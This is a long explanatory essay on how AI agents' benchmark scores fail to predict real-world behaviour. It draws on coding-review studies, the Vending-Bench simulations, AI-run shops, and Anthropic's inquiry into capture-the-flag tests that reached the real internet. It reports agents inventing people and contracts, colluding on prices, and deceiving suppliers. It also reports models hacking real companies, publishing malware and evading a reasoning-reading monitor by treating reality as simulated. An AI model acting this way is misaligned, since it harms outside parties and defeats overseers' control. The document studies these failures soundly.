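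In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each pull request. They also reviewed 47 human pull requests that the projects had accepted years earlier, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a merge rate of 34% scores 50%.

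After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24 points below the automated test scores, compared with 35 points without it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 57% of tasks, while maintainers would have merged about 22%, or 33% after the adjustment. Some rejected code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem. According to *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a commentary on the results by Entropic Thoughts, the models succeed half the time on 50-minute tasks if the code only has to pass the tests, but that falls to 8-minute tasks if a maintainer has to approve it.

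Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. METR looked for such cases among 27 tasks and found one.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, so METR does not claim that the agents could not write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

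The comparisons support the claim that average scores fall, but they don't show that the fall is hard to predict. Once METR had measured the gap, a forecaster could lower the next model's test score by a similar amount. The gap may have been growing by about 10 points a year, but this result depended on which models METR included. Maintainers' individual decisions are harder to predict, because maintainers would have rejected about a third of the human-written code that their own projects had once accepted.

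### Falls that follow a straight line

The strongest evidence that a drop in accuracy can be predicted comes from image classifiers. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models on data like their training data and on data from a different source. For many changes in data source, plotting each model's accuracy on the familiar data against its accuracy on the new data gave points close to a straight line.

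The line is clearest on a probit scale, which converts each accuracy to a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The table gives R², which measures how well a line fitted the results and equals 1 when every point lies exactly on the line.

| Shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs, collected in the same way as the CIFAR-10 test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
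| New photographs, collected in the same way as the ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models without that training | 63 | 0.536 |

On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the same line fitted models built with old and new methods, trained on large and small datasets, and measured at every stage of training. The line can therefore be used to forecast a new model's accuracy after the shift from its accuracy before the shift alone.

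Miller and colleagues also proved that a line appears in a simplified case. Suppose the examples of two classes form two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and the spread of each cloud by γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary,

probit(accuracy after) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(accuracy before)

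If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 95% accuracy has a probit of 1.645. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 1.15, or 87.5% accuracy. A classifier with 99% accuracy falls to about 95%. The more accurate classifier loses fewer points, and both losses are predictable. The approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows.

The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. If an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction, the line can disappear. Moving the coin in CoinRun resembles that case, because the researchers changed the one feature that separated the intended goal from the learned one.

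The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data can also fail without an adversary. In one study, models learned to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on images from those hospitals had accuracies ranging from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% at a new hospital. The spread remained after the researchers averaged each model's results over ten training runs. Adding simple random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs also weakened the relationship, giving an R² of 0.44. The R² was 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the photographs.

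Models with higher accuracy before a shift in the data can even have lower accuracy after it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that this can happen when the training data are noisy and contain irrelevant features that a model can pick up.

Even where a line exists, a forecaster needs results from some models in the new environment to draw it. The method therefore suits a company that has already used several agents in a setting and wants to forecast how the next one will perform, but it can't help where nobody has tested any agents.

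A line with an upward slope also preserves the ranking of models, even though every score changes. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, makes the related prediction that agents judging their own work will find it easier to tell which of their versions is better than whether a version will hold up in use.

The experiments on agents can't establish whether their scores follow such lines. Miller and colleagues had hundreds of models for most shifts, while the grid-world study, METR's comparison with maintainers and the main AgentSWE comparison had five each. AgentSWE's 11 high-scoring agents are a reason for caution, because their visible scores were all above 90 and gave a customer almost no information about their unseen scores. But their builders had worked directly on the visible examples, whereas Miller and colleagues measured accuracy before the shift on test images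 that the models had not trained on.

### Which tasks will fail

A line forecasts an average, so it might show that a classifier will get 87.5% of new images right, but not which ones. Research on language models suggests that forecasts for single tasks also get worse after a shift, though they don't become useless. *PredictaBoard* (2025) trained assessors on one set of exam-style questions and tested them on a different benchmark. The assessors' forecasts were less useful there, and the combinations of model and assessor that had worked best on familiar questions were no longer the best. ADeLe's forecasts also weakened on new benchmarks.

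An agent's scores may be hard to predict even on new tasks within the same subject. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested how well language models could predict one column of a data table from the others, without training on examples. Accuracy varied so much between columns of the same table that good results on some were a poor guide to the rest. However, different models tended to do well on the same tasks, and task difficulty didn't fully explain this. One model's results on a new task can therefore help predict another's.

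*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) offers stronger evidence against the claim that individual failures are hard to foresee. Researchers look for the parts of a model's internal state that carry out a particular step of a task. To test a candidate, they copy that part of the state from one input to another and check whether the output changes as expected. The paper finds that researchers can use mechanisms identified this way to predict whether the model will answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs. This requires access to the model's internal workings, which most customers of commercial models don't have. Predicting whether one answer is correct is also easier than predicting the result of an agent's long run of actions.

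## The same business run in simulation and in a real shop

Experiments that change an agent's surroundings usually compare one artificial setting with another. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has had agents run the same kind of business both in simulation and in real life. In February 2025 it published Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine. By the end of March, Anthropic's model Claude was running a small shop in Anthropic's office, in a trial the two companies called Project Vend.

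### The simulated machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and charged it $2 a day to operate a simulated vending machine. The agent could search the web, send and read email, check its money and stock, and keep notes. A second agent did the work that would be physical in real life, such as filling the machine, collecting cash and changing prices. Each action moved the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours.

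The agent bought stock by emailing wholesalers, and GPT-4o wrote their replies using information about real suppliers. The customers never said anything, and a formula calculated each day's sales from prices, weather, time of year and product variety, plus some random noise.

A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, but ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but the agent could see only the latest 30,000 at any time. The score was the agent's final net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock at wholesale prices. Each model had five runs, and one person played once for comparison.

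| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Runs that ended above $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 3 of 5 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 4 of 5 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 1 of 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 1 of 5 |

The last column shows whether the median run ended above $500. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash made a profit on average, but their median runs did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's three profitable runs ended at about $3,375 on average, and the other two ended at $500 or less.

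Most breakdowns began when the agent assumed too early that a delivery had arrived. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent told the second agent to stock the goods. If they were due later in the day, the second agent reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents often reacted to the error as a crisis.

In one run of about 18 days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that it had closed the business, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action over goods that had in fact arrived, and shortened its deadline from 30 days to one second. After a similar mistake, o3-mini began describing its tool requests in words instead of issuing them, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

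Backlund and Petersson doubt that a full memory causes these failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

### The first shop

The real shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month. The agent chose the products, set the prices, searched for suppliers, kept notes and talked with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, also acted as the wholesaler.

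The agent found suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for harmful ones, but the shop lost money. Customers persuaded it to give them discount codes and free goods. One employee pointed out that offering a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of customers were staff. The agent announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

The agent's worst loss came from metal cubes. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others then ordered metal items too. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then bought a large number and sold them at a loss. It also turned down an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

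On 31 March 2025, the agent described a conversation with "Sarah" at Andon Labs about restocking, but nobody of that name worked there. When an employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. It claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' home in the cartoon. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

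Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described an invented meeting in which that team told it that someone had modified it to think it was a person as an April Fool's joke. After passing on this explanation, it returned to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or why it ended.

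### More machines and a second phase

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI-related companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. During a "Happy Hour", one agent offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 and sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. By its own estimate, the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, and it had taken in $40 for them. It cancelled the orders after a customer questioned the finances.

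Other customers copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No sale went through, because a person had to approve every purchase.

A follow-up report from Anthropic, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), describes the second phase of the office trial. Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, replaced the original model. The agent also got a customer database, a web browser, payment links, reminders and a stock list that showed what it had paid for each item. New instructions made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

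Anthropic also added a "chief executive" agent to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts then fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects the shop became profitable despite this agent, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots.

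The agents still went along with people who misled them or asked for something unwise. Both were ready to fix a price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them about a 1958 US law against onion futures. The shopkeeper had no authority to hire, but it offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. In a vote on the chief executive's name, it accepted one employee's unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted, then announced that a member of staff had become the actual chief executive.

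Anthropic also let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* try the setups from both phases. Futurism reports that the agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The journalists persuaded it to give away its entire stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

### Higher scores and dishonest agents

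Andon Labs released a harder simulation, Vending-Bench 2, later in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version draws on lessons from the real deployments and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Each run covers a simulated year, and a model's score is its average final bank balance over five runs.

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, according to Futurism. By late July 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the ranking with $11,182, TechFeed reports. That is less than a fifth of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn.

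Newer models did not always score higher. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) said that Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 had both done worse on the benchmark than the older Opus 4.7. Petersson thinks Opus 4.8 did worse because Anthropic had removed some training in business skills.

In a version called Arena, several agents run competing machines and can email each other. Many formed price cartels and often broke the agreements later. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 broke 11 truces and invented rival quotes to bargain with suppliers. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

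This conduct changed between versions of Claude. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports less price-fixing than in earlier models. Anthropic announced that Opus 5, a later model, had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

The simulated setting may also encourage such conduct. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes the model's reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". That reasoning would not apply to real customers, but the model might still use it if it did not recognise them as real.

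### A store and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. AI agents managed both and hired human staff. Claude models ran the store. Accounts shown by Petersson put the store's bank balance at about $100,000 on 4 March and $66,612 on 22 June, a fall partly due to rent. The store made 512 sales worth $17,194, and running the AI models cost $15,744, or about 92 cents for every dollar of revenue.

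In August, the store's agent decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had forgotten its own attendance policy. People reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which managed the café at first, arranged electricity, internet access and a permit for outdoor seating. But it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). It ordered too much bread on some days and ordered too late on others. An Andon Labs staff member suggested that the agent forgot past orders once they dropped out of the text it could see.

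When a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, the agent explained how to get a barista to apply it. The café lost about $6,000 under Gemini, not counting fixed costs, and Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5.

The new agent was harder to fool but made a different mistake. When asked to justify the opening hours, it said the café had no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at other times. The café still wasn't profitable in November. According to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026), the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

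### Failures that the simulation missed

| Failure | In the simulations | In the real businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on events that hadn't happened | Stocking goods before they arrived | Discussing restocking with an employee who didn't exist |
| Treating a setback as a crisis | Reporting a $2 fee to the FBI | Writing of a "nuclear" payment crisis when staff were slow to reply |
| Buying unnecessary stock | Ordering more while the storeroom was full enough | Ordering 3,000 gloves for a café |
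| Charging too little | GPT-4o mini outsold the person but earned less | Selling metal cubes below cost |
| Giving in to customers' arguments | Impossible in the first version | Discounts, free goods and a $1 car |
| Accepting false authority | Not part of the first version | Obeying a copied employee profile |
| Price-fixing with rival agents | Frequent in Arena | No rival agents to collude with |

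A reader of the original paper could have expected the real agent to misread its situation and overreact, but would have had little warning about how customers would behave. In the simulation, a formula reduced sales when the price was high, whereas a real customer could ask for a discount, mention one that somebody else had received, and try again the next day. Anthropic's staff began testing the agent's limits as soon as they could talk to it.

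Claims of authority were hard to check for a similar reason. In the simulation, the agent took orders from one set of instructions, but in the office, employees, customers and Andon Labs' staff all wrote to it on the same messaging service. Some customers deliberately imitated the people in charge.

Physical work added delays and deadlines that the agent couldn't see directly. A late bread order meant no sandwiches the next day. As the shop kept running, old orders and policies also dropped out of the agent's memory, although the simulation had already shown that a larger memory doesn't necessarily help.

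Simulated agents got less help after a breakdown. They received only an automatic message telling them to continue, while customers and staff in the real shop could explain the mistake. The first real agent recovered from its identity confusion within about a day, but many simulated agents never recovered. Staff intervention may therefore have hidden how often the real agents would have failed on their own.

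Some failures in the newer simulation were the opposite of those in the shops. The 2025 office agents gave customers too much, while Opus 5 gave simulated customers almost nothing. The models differ, so this comparison can't show whether the setting or the training caused the change. Still, anyone who predicted one result from the other would have been badly wrong.

### What one shop can prove

A single deployment can prove that a failure is possible, but it is little evidence of how often the failure happens. The identity confusion occurred once in about a month. If such episodes are independent and happen at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about one every 40 months to more than five a month.

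The shop's overall result is just as uncertain, because a real shop is a single run. If Backlund and Petersson had run Claude 3.5 Sonnet only once in simulation and gotten one of its two unprofitable runs, they would have missed that it had the highest average.

The cause of the improvement in the second phase is also unclear. The model, the tools and the instructions all changed, and Anthropic says there was no clean break between the phases. The customers' behavior changed too, because employees grew tired of pressing for discounts. No second shop ran the old agent to show how much each change contributed.

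The café has the same problem. Gemini managed it during the publicity of the opening, and GPT-5.5 took over under different conditions. Publicity also makes the San Francisco store's customers unusual. Barmann (2026) argues in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the store has no clear purpose except to market Andon Labs. Some of the store's losses may come from its location or rent, but no person ran a similar store nearby for comparison.

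Andon Labs is trying to make real incidents repeatable by copying a business's records and continuing from that point in simulation. Petersson describes a test based on a radio station run by Gemini, which had played a Nazi marching song at a listener's request. In 25 repeats of the request, Grok 4.3 played the song over 90% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash played it about half the time, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it.

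Even a model that complied in none of the 25 trials could have a true compliance rate of up to about 11%. The test also covers only one request at one station. But it does distinguish models that usually comply from models that rarely do, which the original incident could not.

### Whether simulated profit predicted real profit

For vending machines, results in the simulation and in the real world have improved together. Petersson says that the real machines did poorly at first, became workable about six months later and eventually seemed too easy to run. Newer models also earned more in the simulation. This is consistent with the idea that success in simulation predicts success in the real world, but the improved tools and procedures could explain much of the real-world improvement.

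The prediction has been less accurate for larger businesses. Opus 4.7 led the simulated ranking in mid-2026 and was one of the models that ran the store, which was losing money. A store needs staff, a suitable range of products and enough passing customers to cover the rent, so a high score at running a vending machine may be a poor guide to how well a model runs a store. The simulated market also guarantees some demand for sensible products at sensible prices, which a real store can't count on.

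Opus 4.8 scored much lower than Opus 4.7 in the simulation, then took over the real store from it. Comparing their results in the store isn't a good test of the simulated ranking, because they ran it at different times and each inherited the stock and decisions of the model before it. A better test would give several models similar businesses over the same period, then compare the results with their simulated ranking.

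Andon Labs' radio stations come closest to that design, since four models broadcast during the same weeks and competed for listeners. Which station led still depended on when the audience was measured. Gemini's briefly had nearly 70% of listeners in early June 2026, but Claude's had about 60% by late June.

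## Security tests that reached the real internet

Andon Labs deliberately gave its agents real businesses to run. In 2026, other agents attacked real organisations because their developers made mistakes in testing them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three such incidents on 30 July. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth, along with experiments on why the models had behaved this way.

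All four incidents began as capture-the-flag exercises, which test hacking skill. The model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error in a testing partner's environment had left a connection open. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block hacking in released products.

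### Four exercises with an open connection

| Model | What led it outside the exercise | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A plan to plant software that the fictional company would install | Published a malicious package in a public software repository, then used a security company's leaked credentials to enter its database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 1,800 actions without finding the flag | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, copied user data and deleted an account | The model lost access |
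| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into another organisation's system, which it took for another competitor's target | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It made its own target unreachable by mistake | Broke into an outside system and read one person's personal information | The model used up its token budget |

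The incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. In four of them, Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to register an account with the software repository, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic thought a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before the repository removed it, less than an hour after it was published.

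The early version of Opus 4.6 had identified that the task had become impossible and tried to end it with a command, but another configuration error stopped the command from working. It tried to end the task seven more times during the run.

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. The incidents involved six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of including none of the six. The search missed the fourth incident, which happened in January and was discovered in August, when Anthropic was gathering records for METR. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as severe.

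### From operational error to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. The models had been given false information about their surroundings and told to attack targets. Test environments often include realistic details, so a realistic target wasn't clear proof that the exercise had ended.

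Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the internal research model, the newest, stopped. In the July account, Anthropic suggested that more advanced models might respond better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) identified two alignment problems in addition to the operational one. The September assessment, which examined these two in detail, calls the first "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The second is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also acknowledged that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about what they believed.

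### Replaying an edited record

The September assessment relied partly on resampling. Researchers cut the record of a run at a chosen point and let the model continue from there many times, both with the original record and with something in it changed. If the model acts differently after the change, the changed item probably influenced its behaviour.

Resampling is an intervention of the kind Bellot and colleagues analysed, and it can distinguish between explanations that fit the original run equally well. For example, good evidence that a target is real should stop a model that attacks because it thinks the target is simulated, but not one that attacks because it thinks it has permission.

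The replay method has several weaknesses. An edit may look unnatural to the model. The researchers can't let the model attack real systems again, so in longer replays another model has to simulate the results of its actions. Each replay also keeps the record up to the point where it starts, and harmful actions already in that record may make further ones more likely. AI graders classified most of the results, and the researchers couldn't check them all by hand. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

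### Recognising real systems without stopping

Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. But during the run, the model's written reasoning clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of cases. It described the evidence as part of a simulation in 72% of cases and didn't address whether it was real in the other 27%.

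This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies were asked the question directly, while the model in the run had to raise it itself. The copies also lacked the earlier record, which stated that there was no internet access. Anyone who trusted that statement would have had some reason to treat an ambiguous sign as part of the exercise.

But trust in the instructions doesn't easily explain why Mythos 5 still believed the internet was simulated after seeing so much evidence that it was real. When the model found many real websites, it took them as a sign of a very elaborate simulation. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a genuine attack and "not okay", then decided that the internet was simulated.

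The researchers also stopped at many points in the transcript and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400.

The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% of answers that the researchers described as private notes. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

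The researchers resampled Mythos 5's continuations from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger evidence that the target was real, such as genuine-looking security certificates. The share of continuations in which the model mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

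The model dropped its original plan for publishing the package only when the researchers added a line that unambiguously identified the system as a live host on the public internet, not a replica. With that line, it never continued by the same route, but in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

Tools for examining the model's internal state gave weak signs that it had unstated doubts about being in a simulation. For 19% of the 234 actions in which the model's reasoning referred to a simulation, one tool's output described the environment as real. That output can include made-up details, so Anthropic considers the result inconclusive. The behavioural experiments are stronger evidence, and interpreting them doesn't require knowing what the model believed.

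### Reminders lose their effect within a few turns

The researchers also inserted a user message telling Mythos 5 to interact only with systems named in the task. They varied how many turns the model took after this message before they measured its behaviour.

| Turns between the reminder and the decision | Continuations in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
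| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity makes it more likely to continue. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect on later answers when they planted errors in models' records.

A tester who gives an agent a rule and checks only its next action could therefore greatly overestimate how well it will follow the rule later. The experiment doesn't show how much further compliance would fall after three turns. The model was also already close to a harmful action when it received the rule. A rule in the original instructions might have kept the plan from forming.

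Anthropic now asks testing partners to state in every prompt what is in and out of scope, and to phrase limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone leaves a connection open, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model no rule to follow.

### Different evidence stopped different models

When researchers questioned Opus 4.7 at points during its attack on a real company, it said 89% of the time that the company was real. But it also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation, apparently because it could reach the company's website from the exercise and the names matched. When they asked who had granted the authorisation, it always conceded that it had none. Without prompting, it raised ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays.

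The resampling results fit this explanation. The table shows how often the model took any action against the real company, and how often it did more than read information, for example by changing data or trying to bypass a login.

| Change to the record | Any action | More than reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Registration record of an established business | 67% | 17% |
| Notice on the company's system prohibiting access | 23% | 2% |
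| Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens trying to work out whether the internet it could reach was real, then wrongly concluded that it was in a replica. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays of this period. A separate copy of the model judged 66% of the evidence to be real, compared with 31% in the original reasoning.

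The most encouraging observation in the July account was that this model eventually stopped when it recognised a real company. But when the researchers replayed the run from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, it would still have had a 57% chance of continuing after 100 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

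Whether the model treated the situation as real affected what it did. It stopped every time the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. Giving it a working way to end an impossible task without a penalty also helped. In every replay with that option, it abandoned the task within four turns of finding that its target was down.

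Someone who had studied only Opus 4.7 might have expected any sign that a system was real to be useless as a safeguard, while someone who had studied only the research model might have relied on such signs. Neither could have predicted from a model's hacking score which kind of evidence would stop it, or whether it would quit if it could.

### What testing before release had missed

Anthropic had seen related behaviour before. Its earlier reports described Claude Fable 5 justifying price-fixing in a simulated business and Claude Mythos Preview recklessly searching for users' credentials. But Anthropic's pre-release tests did not show that such behaviour could become this severe.

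The main reason was that Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its limits. A model has little reason to look outside an exercise it can solve, and a plainly artificial exercise doesn't show how the model treats signs that its environment is real. The incidents also developed over hundreds or thousands of actions, and Anthropic is now adapting its tests to cover runs of that length.

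Existing tests also failed to reveal the importance of a training decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included exercises meant to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks where the model was rewarded for accepting failure. Anthropic left these exercises out of the second version's training because of concerns that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it more usable, and Anthropic released it.

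Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake. It later took a checkpoint from midway through the model's reinforcement learning and trained it with a wider set of exercises. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the new version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. A potentially important difference had therefore looked like noise in the earlier tests. Similarly, D'Amour and colleagues' standard test did not distinguish between classifiers that behaved differently on pixelated pictures.

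Training may also have encouraged the assumption that the internet was simulated. Most training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes it is in one will usually be right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used this conclusion in its reasoning to excuse reckless or dishonest behaviour. As with goal misgeneralization, training in simulations doesn't fully determine what the model will do when the environment is real. But these episodes became less common during training, and Anthropic found no single cause of the model's biased reasoning.

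### Simulated versions of the incidents

To measure the behaviour more systematically, Anthropic built new exercises in which an AI "auditor" simulated the environment. One was a capture-the-flag task that the model could solve only by going outside the stated limits. The researchers counted severely harmful actions, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an external system. In another set of tasks, the model could succeed only by probing or crossing the boundary of its test environment.

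| Model | Severe harm in the capture-the-flag task | Attempts to cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The figures in the first column come from 150 runs, and each has a margin of error of about 11 points by Hoeffding's inequality. The two newer models therefore can't be ranked against each other, but both clearly did better than Mythos 5. The order is different in the second column, where Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary more often than Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.1 never tried.

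Anthropic warns against treating these percentages as forecasts. The auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real work produces an impossible task with unclear permissions. Every model that caused severe harm had also described at least part of its surroundings as fake, which was correct in these exercises. In 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model believed the infrastructure was real but the people were bots or actors.

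The newer models caused severe harm only after describing the environment as simulated. They might therefore behave better around real systems, or they might make the same excuse about those systems, as Mythos 5 did.

Anthropic also placed newer models at critical points in the original records. Opus 5 declined to take the next harmful step every time in the Mythos 5 record, about half the time in the Opus 4.7 record and almost never in the research model's record. Mythos 5.1 declined in about 75% to 85% of replays of each record. Each replay tested only a single step that followed another model's actions, so the results don't show how either newer model would act from the start. But Opus 5's results show that a model's good behaviour in one reconstructed incident may not predict its behaviour in another.

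### Whether monitors would have raised an alarm

Monitoring an agent's actions can limit damage even if nobody predicted the behaviour. Anthropic replayed the first three incidents through monitors it already used elsewhere. The filters on its released models, which block hacking, would have stopped all three almost immediately. Cybersecurity tests leave those filters off because they would block the exercise too.

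Another monitor checks each proposed action when Claude works autonomously as a coding agent. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that model's actions looked like normal steps in a capture-the-flag exercise.

A third monitor, which reads records after the fact, performed worst in the most serious case. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers gave it only the actions and results, it flagged about half. A model's reasoning can therefore make a monitor less reliable, even though reading that reasoning was one of Anthropic's main ways of studying the incidents.

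### The UK institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a related incident in July 2026, but it had given the models internet access on purpose. AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions to find out what they can do, according to its *Incident Report*. The law firm Pinsent Masons says AISI had not explicitly told the models what they were prohibited from doing online.

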